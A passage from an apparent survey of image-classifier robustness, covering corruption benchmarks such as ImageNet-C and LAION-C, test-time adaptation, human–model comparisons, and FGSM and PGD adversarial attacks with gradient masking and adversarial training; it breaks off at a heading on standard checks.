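They chose the closest alteration rather than the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples to learn to handle a corruption. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

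The team then compared 512 augmentation schemes, one for each combination of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption generally gave lower error on it. Brightness was one exception, possibly because it varies widely between ordinary photographs.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the old test. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard of blanked-out squares and patterns of concentric waves, to make a test called ImageNet-C̄. They set its severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 has about the same error on it as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection procedure before seeing the augmentation methods' scores. The table gives plain top-1 error, not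 mCE, for ResNet-50s.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain over ordinary training, old set (points) | Gain, new set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
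| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, keeps only an eighth of its gain. AugMix and DeepAugment, which use a wider range of alterations, keep more than half of theirs. The ranking also changes, as Patch Gaussian and AugMix are level on the old set but four points apart on the new one.

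The new set also has only ten corruptions, and its average depends heavily on which ones are included. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment would score 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 31 points on one kind of patterned noise but by about two points on inverse sparkles.

A general increase in difficulty can't explain the lost gains. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to their design or to extra training data. On the new set, three did two to three points better, one did the same, and one did about one point worse. Gains from augmentation on ImageNet-C are therefore partly real and partly specific to the test, and the proportions vary too much between methods to apply a standard correction.

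### Web photographs that already contain the damage

Many classifiers now learn from large collections of web images that nobody has sorted for quality. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that these collections already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so a web-trained model may score highly on ImageNet-C because it saw similar corruptions in training.

They support this in three ways. Searching LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, they easily found pictures resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections by the features a network extracts from them, and found that LAION was closer to ImageNet-C (about 40) than to their own new test (about 70). Finally, modern models all scored similarly high on ImageNet-C but differed widely on the new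 test.

This makes overlap likely but does not measure its effect. A search can find blurred photographs without showing how common they are, and models would also plateau on ImageNet-C if they had become good at generalising. Li and colleagues did not run the direct experiment, which would be to train the same network with and without the damaged web pictures.

Their replacement test, LAION-C, uses distortions too artificial to be common on the web, each at five intensities:

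- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of similar colour.
- Glitch moves random rectangles sideways and shifts the colour channels against each other.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
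- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid.

The mosaic and sticker corruptions add misleading local detail, so a model has to use the whole image. The glitch and vertical-line corruptions destroy texture, which many networks rely on. The designers set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

The test uses ImageNet validation images from 285 classes, merged into 16 broad ones such as dog, boat and chair. Each broad class has 273 images, and distorting them produces about 131,000 pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, plus the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024 and now several generations old. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds apiece and had two seconds after each to click on one of 16 icons.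 The table gives top-1 accuracy averaged over the five intensities. Random guessing would score about 6%.

| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitch | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (large transformer) | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02 (large transformer) | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
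| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people on unfamiliar distortions. However, each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the last row combines the top scorers from groups of about six people, with 300 images each. Picking the best of several short tests favours lucky scores, so these top scorers would probably do a little worse on a second try.

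The models' lead over people comes from luminance, shapes and stickers, while the best models and people are close on the other three distortions. At the highest intensity, the shapes hide about 93% of the object on average and the stickers about 92%, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then classify the image from the remaining background. The background is real information, but a model that uses a patch of water to label an image "boat" hasn't recognised a boat.

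Some of the distorted pictures hold more information than models normally extract. When the team trained a large vision transformer on 336,000 images with the same six distortions, the model's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The model may have learned cues that people never use, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can still see the objects.

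Models and people also make mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, $\kappa$ is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. Between models and people it never rose much above 0.4, though 1 would mean identical successes and failures.

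### Letting a network adjust to the damage

The people in the LAION-C experiment saw 300 images with the same distortion and could get used to it. The standard ImageNet-C test doesn't let networks adapt in this way, since it scores each image as if the network had never seen that corruption before. Letting a network adapt raises its score considerably, and the simplest method requires no labels or retraining.

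Many networks, including ResNet-50, contain batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the values $z$ in each feature map (the output of one learned filter) and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, so that the next layer receives values on a consistent scale. For new images, the network normally uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training images. Suppose a feature map had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog changes these to 1 and 0.5. After normalisation, the values have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0 and 1, and the later layers were not trained on such input.

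Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed these statistics on the corrupted images themselves. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports the same effect from independent work. With only a few images the new estimates are unreliable, so Schneider's team mixes them with the old ones:

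$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}},$$

and does the same for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of corrupted images, and $N$ sets how much the training statistics count. With $n = 8$ and $N = 16$, they get two thirds of the weight. The table gives mCE.

| Network | One image at a time, no adjustment | Batches of 8 | Batches of 4,096 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
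| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment + AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 |

Adjusting with even a single image lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4 when $N$ was 16. Large batches raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%, and all 25 ordinary networks in a standard software library improved, often by about ten points of mCE. Much of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-C therefore comes from a mismatch of scale inside the network, since it can still use the same features once the scale is corrected. The adjusted plain ResNet-50 also has a lower mCE than the unadjusted one trained with AugMix (62.2 against 65.3), so a ranking that mixes adjusted and unadjusted scores is misleading.

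The method failed where no single shift affected all the images. It brought no improvement on ImageNetV2, which suggests that the fall in accuracy there has little to do with image statistics of this kind. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities together, ResNet-50's error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method also did not help networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The mCE of one barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and that of a larger one rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

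Schneider and colleagues argue that the standard test understates robustness in many applications where the same corruption affects a series of images. A dirty lens on a factory camera damages thousands of pictures in the same way, a hospital scanner has the same flaws from one patient to the next, and a sandstorm affects many frames in a row. They want papers to report scores with and without adjustment.

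Researchers have since developed stronger methods that also change the network's weights as test images arrive. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists errors on ImageNet-C at severity 5 of 82.0% for an unadjusted ResNet-50, 65.2% with recomputed statistics, and 62.5% with TENT, which also adjusts some weights to make the network's predictions more confident. The best method it lists reaches 54.8%.

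These results depend on favourable conditions. The usual protocol presents each corruption in a long block, in a fixed order and always at severity 5, with the classes well mixed. Maharana and colleagues warn against treating the figures as predictions of performance in use, where several kinds of change may occur together. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) uses a harder "wild" setting, in which the mix of classes drifts, images come one at a time, or different corruptions share a batch. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports error rates above 95% for weight-changing methods when images came one at a time. *MixTTA* (2026) reports progress under all three wild conditions, but the best average accuracy at severity 5 with a drifting mix of classes was only 43.6%.

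Long runs of adaptation can also increase error. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, TENT had an average error of 20.7% after one pass through the 15 corruptions, against 43.5% for the unadjusted network. After ten passes without a reset, its error could exceed 50%, as its own wrong predictions reinforced each other. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no such collapse in a run of 256 batches. Ten passes in the usual batches of 200 images come to 7,500 batches, so the shorter run probably ended too early to show it.

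Whether adjusting a network to the test images counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) trains the network on a label-free side task while test images stream in, and its accuracy curves look, in the researchers' words, "as if we were training on the test set". The network never sees the test labels, but it does learn from the images it is scored on. This is a fair model of a fixed camera with a constant fault. The standard score, without adjustment, is the right one for a website that receives single photographs from thousands of different phones.

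Recomputed statistics are also useless for networks without batch normalisation, which include most vision transformers. Maharana and colleagues summarise a test in which a transformer labelled street scenes slightly worse with batch-normalisation methods than with no adjustment.

### People and networks on the same damaged pictures

When Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks the same distorted photographs in 2018, people did far better. Each observer chose among 16 everyday categories. Researchers still reanalyse data from this work, partly to find out which distortions leave the images recognisable.

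Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, tested four people on each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. People scored clearly above chance on 54 of them. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving the other 11 out of comparisons between people and models, because errors on unrecognisable pictures don't show how either sees.

They also object to dividing by AlexNet's errors, as mCE does, because that only swaps one arbitrary scale for another. Their own scale starts from human accuracy. They convert each person's accuracy $p$ to a logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and compute

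$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{\text{distorted}} - \bar{l}_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $\bar{l}$ is the mean logit and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted pictures. For example, if mean accuracy fell from 90% to 70% and $s_{\text{clean}}$ were 0.4, the score would be (0.85 − 2.20)/0.4, or about −3.4. A given score means the same loss for people whether the cause is blur or noise, which ImageNet-C's severity numbers do not guarantee.

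*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing people on ImageNet-C itself. It compared 7,718 people recruited online with 21 models on 14 corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C, counting its extra set for tuning. The participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

Shen and colleagues measured image damage with visual information fidelity, a formula that estimates how much of the original picture's visible information survives. Damage $v$ runs from 0 (untouched) to 1 (nothing left), and a model's score is its average accuracy over that range. A fixed corruption setting is a poor measure of damage because the same increase in brightness can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark photograph.

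On this scale, ImageNet-C covers between 33% of the range (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). Almost all its Gaussian-noise images have damage above 0.5, so mild noise has little effect on the score. This affects rankings. Two networks that scored nearly the same on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise differed over the full range, and another pair swapped order.

No model matched people's accuracy over the full range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the three best models overtook people once damage passed 0.85. People's overall lead seems to conflict with the LAION-C result, but the two studies used different damage and models. Viewing time does not explain the difference, since Shen's participants had far less time than Li's and still outperformed the models. More likely reasons are that people are especially good with blur, and that models gain an advantage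 when an object is mostly covered or nearly lost in noise.

Similar accuracy can also hide different kinds of error. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) used about 83,000 human answers from Geirhos's experiments to count one-way confusions, such as calling cats dogs more often than dogs cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of class pairs and networks in 54%, but the networks' imbalances were more than three times as large as people's. Networks tend to give the same few answers to many different damaged pictures. Training on distorted images made the imbalances smaller but did not spread them across class pairs as they are in people.

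None of these studies settles whether images at ImageNet-C's highest severity, which *SwordBench* omits, leave enough to recognise. DeiT-S classified about 40% of them correctly, so at least that share held usable information, though some of it may have come from the background. Low-contrast images also seem to stay recognisable. Xu and colleagues found that people still agreed closely on which pictures they could recognise at a level labelled C05, probably 5% of normal contrast, which is about what ImageNet-C keeps at severity 5. Heavy noise is more doubtful, since human accuracy drops steeply once damage passes about 0.8. Until someone tests people on those exact images, it would make sense to report severity 5 separately from the other severities and for each corruption.

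### Keeping or replacing ImageNet-C

The best argument for keeping ImageNet-C is that its results are useful even when a model has trained on similar corruptions. A company whose customers send blurred photographs wants to know whether its classifier can classify them, even if it learned to do so from blurred web pictures. ImageNet-C also suits regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed test after every change to a system to check that nothing has got worse. ImageNet-C needs no new photographs or labels, the strength of each corruption is known exactly, and everyone can use the same stored files. If a model loses five points on JPEG compression after an update, its behaviour has changed, whatever images it was trained on.

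ImageNet-C is also still useful for comparing models, because its scores go back to 2019 and it ranks models much as the newer LAION-C does. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means they put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

The case for replacing ImageNet-C is strongest when a high score is meant to show that a model can handle damage nobody anticipated. Mintun and colleagues give the example of a driving system that does well on the common corruptions but fails in glare, which is not among them. ImageNet-C can still test this for models trained only on ImageNet, without augmentations that resemble its corruptions. For web-trained models it probably can't, and LAION-C is the better choice, although cameras rarely produce distortions like its mosaics.

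A new corruption test will not stay new for long. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C, but Hendrycks and Dietterich made the same request for their corruptions, and methods that resemble those corruptions still gained an advantage. Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting corruptions into training, tuning and test sets, as researchers do with images. The test corruptions would have to look unlike the others. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C do not meet that requirement because they are too similar to the 15 in the test.

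## Small adversarial perturbations and the FGSM attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to fool one particular classifier on one image, unlike the distortions in ImageNet-C and LAION-C. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest common way to compute one. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014, when finding a perturbation still required a slow search for each image.

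### The perturbation budget

Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and $x'$ its altered copy. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the change to any single value:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The L∞ limit does not restrict how many pixel values change, and attacks usually change nearly all of them. The allowed images form a box around the original, with one dimension for each pixel value.

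The same budget allows a smaller change if a program applies it after normalising the image instead of before. Software for ImageNet networks usually normalises an image by subtracting the average of each colour and dividing by that colour's standard deviation, which is about 0.225. A step of 1/255, or about 0.004, then becomes about 0.017. A budget of 0.004 applied after normalisation therefore allows less than a quarter of the intended change.

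Some studies use perturbation budgets smaller than one pixel-value step (1/255), such as 0.25/255. An ordinary image file cannot store changes this small, so researchers feed the altered pixel values straight into the network. These tests measure how sensitive the network is, but nobody could carry out the attack by sending an image file.

### Deriving the attack

The attacker looks for the point in the box where the loss $J$ is highest. Searching a box with 150,528 dimensions exhaustively is impossible, so FGSM replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation at the original image. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, with the weights and the correct label $y$ held fixed. For a small change $\eta$,

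$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i.$$

Each term of the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise every term separately. Since $\eta_i$ must lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the largest possible value of $g_i\eta_i$ is $\epsilon|g_i|$. The attacker reaches it by adding $\epsilon$ where the gradient is positive and subtracting $\epsilon$ where it is negative. This gives

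$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big),$$

which raises the approximate loss by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. No other change within the budget raises it more, so FGSM is the best possible attack if the loss is linear throughout the box. The program finally cuts off any value that has fallen below 0 or risen above 1.

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit on the perturbation applies to each pixel value separately, so changing every value by the full amount raises the approximate loss the most. For example, suppose an image has three pixel values, the gradient is (0.5, −2, 0.1) and each value may change by at most 0.01. FGSM changes the values by (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01) and raises the approximate loss by 0.01 × 2.6 = 0.026. Scaling the gradient down until its largest entry fits the limit would change them by (+0.0025, −0.01, +0.0005) and raise the approximate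 loss by only 0.021.

Computing an FGSM perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as one training step on the same image.

### Why tiny changes add up

Consider the simplest classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and decides between two classes according to whether the total is above some threshold. Suppose it takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so $n$ = 150,528, and that every weight has the same size $m$, though some are positive and some negative. At a budget of 1/255, the attack shifts every term of the sum in the same direction, and the total changes by

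$$\epsilon\, m\, n = \frac{150{,}528}{255}\,m \approx 590\,m.$$

Now replace the attack with random noise of the same size, which raises or lowers each value by 1/255 on the flip of a coin. Most of the changes cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is

$$\epsilon\, m \sqrt{n} = \frac{388}{255}\,m \approx 1.5\,m.$$

The attack is 388 times as effective as the noise, because its advantage is the square root of the number of pixel values in the image, which is 150,528. Random noise would have to change each pixel value by about 1.5 to match it, which is more than the range from black to white.

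Whether a shift of 590$m$ changes the decision depends on how far the scores of ordinary images lie from the threshold. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, scores would have a standard deviation of 0.25 × 388$m$, or 97$m$, and the attack would shift an image's score by about six times that much. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, so real scores can vary much more. Even so, limiting the change to each pixel value does little to limit the total effect when there are many values, because in the model the effect grows in proportion to $n$ while the limit stays the same.

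Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on small pictures of handwritten digits. It confused 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases without the attack and in 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25. These pictures have only 784 pixels, so the attack needs a far larger budget than on a photograph, but people can still read the digits. For a linear classifier, no other change within the budget does more damage than FGSM.

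Training with random noise gave neural networks little or no protection against FGSM. A network without protection misclassified 89.4% of the digits that FGSM had altered, while networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The linear model explains this result. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so random noise rarely resembles the attack.

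### Where real networks differ from the linear model

Unequal weights reduce the attack's advantage over noise. If all the weight were spread equally over 1% of the pixel values, the attack would be about 39 times as effective as the noise, instead of 388 times.

A more important difference is that a neural network's gradient changes as the image changes. Goodfellow's team argued that this hardly matters, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests that argument on networks whose output consists of many linear pieces joined at bends. If the argument held strictly, an image and its FGSM copy would lie on the same piece. In fact they lie on different pieces, and the path between them crosses more bends than a path in a random direction. The loss can still rise steadily along a path with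 many small bends, which is enough for FGSM to work. How far it keeps rising depends on the budget and the network.

The linear account was also meant to explain why a change computed for one network often fools others. Such changes transfer less well between networks of different designs. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, computed changes of one brightness step for vision transformers and tested them on ResNets, and vice versa. The network they were tested on lost between 0.2 and 2.5 points of accuracy. Larger changes might transfer better, but at this size an attack mostly affects only the network it was computed for.

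### Taking several steps

The obvious improvement on FGSM is to recompute the gradient along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and returns to the box whenever a step leaves it:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{proj}\Big(x_k + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\Big).$$

If a pixel value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, the projection, written "proj", resets it to the nearest allowed value. Researchers often start PGD from a random point in the box, repeat it from several such points and keep the result with the highest loss. PGD without the random start is called iterative FGSM or the basic iterative method.

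Each step of an iterative attack takes one gradient computation per image, the same as the whole of FGSM. An attack with fifty steps and five restarts therefore takes 250 gradient computations per image, or 12.5 million for the original validation set, compared with 50,000 for FGSM.

### Ordinary networks on ImageNet

Two studies ran both attacks on networks that had not been trained to resist them. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested the ResNet-50 that comes with the PyTorch library and seven networks of the same design that had learned their features without labels, running PGD for 20 and for 40 steps. Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, compared about 35 networks on the original validation set, using five-step PGD with a step size of half the budget. Both papers give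 budgets as plain numbers such as 0.25 and 1. These must be in units of 1/255, because a budget of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

| Network | Budget | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.25/255 | 76.1% | 38.8% | 35.3% | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 76.1% | 12.2% | 0.4% | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 76.1% | 12.2% | 0.9% | 5 |
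| ResNet-50, second version | 1/255 | 79.0% | 36.3% | 12.5% | 5 |
| Inception v3 | 1/255 | 77.4% | 22.5% | 3.1% | 5 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 1/255 | 83.0% | 44.6% | 18.5% | 5 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 1/255 | 79.9% | 40.7% | 16.7% | 5 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 1/255 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 21.3% | 5 |

The first two rows are from Çağatan and colleagues, and the others are from Mao and colleagues. The two teams' FGSM figures for ResNet-50 agree to one decimal place, so they probably tested the same published weights.

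A perturbation of a quarter of one brightness step is enough to remove half of ResNet-50's correct answers. At this size, FGSM and PGD are within four points of each other, and FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD on four of the eight networks in the study by Çağatan and colleagues. The loss must therefore be close to linear over this distance. At one full step, ResNet-50's accuracy is 12.2% under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD, so most of the images it still classifies correctly under FGSM can be misclassified with a perturbation of the same size that FGSM fails to find.

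The number of PGD steps also matters. The same ResNet-50 scored 0.9% after five steps, 0.37% after 20 and 0.28% after 40.

The second ResNet-50 has the same size and design as the first, but three times its accuracy under FGSM and 14 times its accuracy under PGD. It was probably trained with a newer recipe. Calling a network "ResNet-50" is therefore not enough when reporting its accuracy under attack.

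### Budgets of 2/255 and more

At larger budgets, FGSM results on ordinary networks become harder to interpret. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved top-1 accuracy at the smallest budget tried, but accuracy then stayed about the same up to 32/255 and fell to nearly zero only at 128/255. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), gives ImageNet error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32, or accuracies of 31% to 37%. These accuracies are higher than the 22.5% that Mao's copy of Inception v3 scored at 1/255. The two copies may differ, but single networks show the same pattern.

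Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. They used Imagenette, a subset of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with 3,925 validation images. Their PGD attack took ten steps from a random start, each a quarter of the perturbation budget.

| Budget | ResNet-50, FGSM | ResNet-50, PGD | ViT-B/16, FGSM | ViT-B/16, PGD |
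|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2/255 | 92.3% | 13.0% | 91.1% | 17.6% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 7.3% | 86.5% | 4.2% |
| 8/255 | 92.9% | 3.7% | 83.1% | 0.8% |
| 12/255 | 93.7% | 2.6% | 82.3% | 0.3% |

PGD reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to 13.0% with a change of two steps in pixel value. From the FGSM results alone, a reader would conclude that a change of 12 steps in every pixel value has little effect.

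These scores are not comparable with those on full ImageNet. An accuracy of 99.8% without attack suggests the networks only had to choose among Imagenette's ten classes. On full ImageNet, a slight change to an image can switch the prediction from one dog breed to another, but Imagenette has few classes that similar. The ResNet-50 also scores about 80% on ImageNet, so it is probably a version trained with newer methods.

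### What a curve of accuracy against budget shows

Accuracy at a single perturbation budget does not show how accurate a network was on clean images or how quickly its accuracy fell as the budget grew. Two networks that both score 20% at 1/255 may have scored 80% and 40% on clean images, or one may have lost most of its accuracy by 0.1/255 while the other kept most of its accuracy until 0.8/255.

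The ranking of two networks can also reverse as the budget grows. Çağatan and colleagues tested a transformer and a ResNet-50, both trained with MoCo v3, under FGSM. At a quarter step, the transformer scored 46.7% and the ResNet-50 scored 42.7%. At a full step, the ResNet-50 scored higher, with 15.5% against 13.2%. Testing at only one of these budgets would have missed the reversal.

The shape of the curve also helps check the attack. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If measured accuracy rises, as it does for ResNet-50 on Imagenette, the attack is missing perturbations that it found at a smaller budget.

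With a budget of 128/255, the attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey. All images then become identical, so any classifier that gives this image one answer is right for only one class in a thousand, and its worst-case accuracy is at most 0.1%. If measured accuracy is still well above 0.1% at this budget, the attack has failed to find the worst-case perturbations.

### Why FGSM gives only an upper bound

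Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier is right at every point in the box. Writing $f(x)$ for the classifier's first choice and $\delta$ for a change within the budget,

$$A_{\text{worst}}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{|\delta|_{\max}\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{\text{FGSM}}) = y_i\big].$$

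FGSM tries a single point, almost always a corner of the box, and leaves all the others untested.

Curvature can hide a nearby failure. Let $t$ be the share of the budget that the attacker has used in the FGSM direction, and suppose that the score of the correct class minus the highest other score is

$$M(t) = 1 - 5t + 5t^2.$$

This margin is 1 at $t = 0$, where the classifier is right, and −0.25 at $t = 0.5$, where it is wrong. At $t = 1$, the point FGSM reaches, the margin is 1 again. FGSM therefore fails on this image at the full budget but would succeed at half of it, which is how accuracy can rise with the budget. PGD moves in small steps, so it stays near the middle, where the gradient reverses.

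A network's gradients can also mislead an attack from the start, making the network look more robust than it is. This is called gradient masking. Harmful perturbations still exist, and the attack fails only because the local gradient points away from them or is too small to be useful.

### A network that passed FGSM and failed PGD

The best-known cause of gradient masking is training on FGSM images. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. The usual formulation sets two goals against each other, with the weights $\theta$ chosen to make the loss small and the change $\delta$ chosen to make it large:

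$$\min_\theta \sum_{i}\ \max_{|\delta|_{\max}\le\epsilon} J(x_i+\delta,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the classifier needs a margin larger than this on each training image, which favours small weights. For a neural network, training can only approximate the maximum by running an attack on each batch of images.

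Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of clean digits and digits attacked with FGSM. Its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they tested it with the same attack they had used in training, and later work shows that this can be misleading.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 using different attacks. All the tests in the table use a perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

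| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM images, 8/255, one run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| On FGSM images, 8/255, another run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM images, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

The networks in the third and fourth rows look by far the most robust under FGSM alone, but PGD fools both of them on every image. Training at 8/255 sometimes produced a network that resists both attacks and sometimes one with masked gradients, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The scores move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, but sampling error cannot explain the difference between 0% and 73%.

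The fourth network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, with 88.5% accuracy under FGSM at 16/255. One likely reason is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute each change, so the altered image contains some information about that label, which a network trained on such images can learn to use.

Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction to find out what had gone wrong. In an ordinary network the loss climbs quickly and stays high, and in a truly robust one it climbs slowly. In the masked networks it rises sharply close to the image and then drops. FGSM takes one long step past the peak and ends where the loss is low, as in the example of the curved margin.

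Training on PGD images largely avoids this problem but is slower. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reports ImageNet results for two transformers trained against five-step PGD at 4/255. The five extra gradient computations mean each training step takes about six times as much computation, and the researchers ran only ten passes over the training images to save time.

| Network and training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
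|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, standard adversarial training | 62.3% | 33.2% | 32.9% | 28.8% |
| ViT-B, improved recipe | 69.1% | 38.0% | 37.5% | 34.6% |
| Swin-B, standard adversarial training | 73.3% | 40.7% | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| Swin-B, improved recipe | 74.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 38.6% |

With ordinary training, Swin-B classifies 83.4% of clean images correctly, nine percentage points more than the best adversarially trained version here. The short training may account for some of that difference.

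### Standard checks

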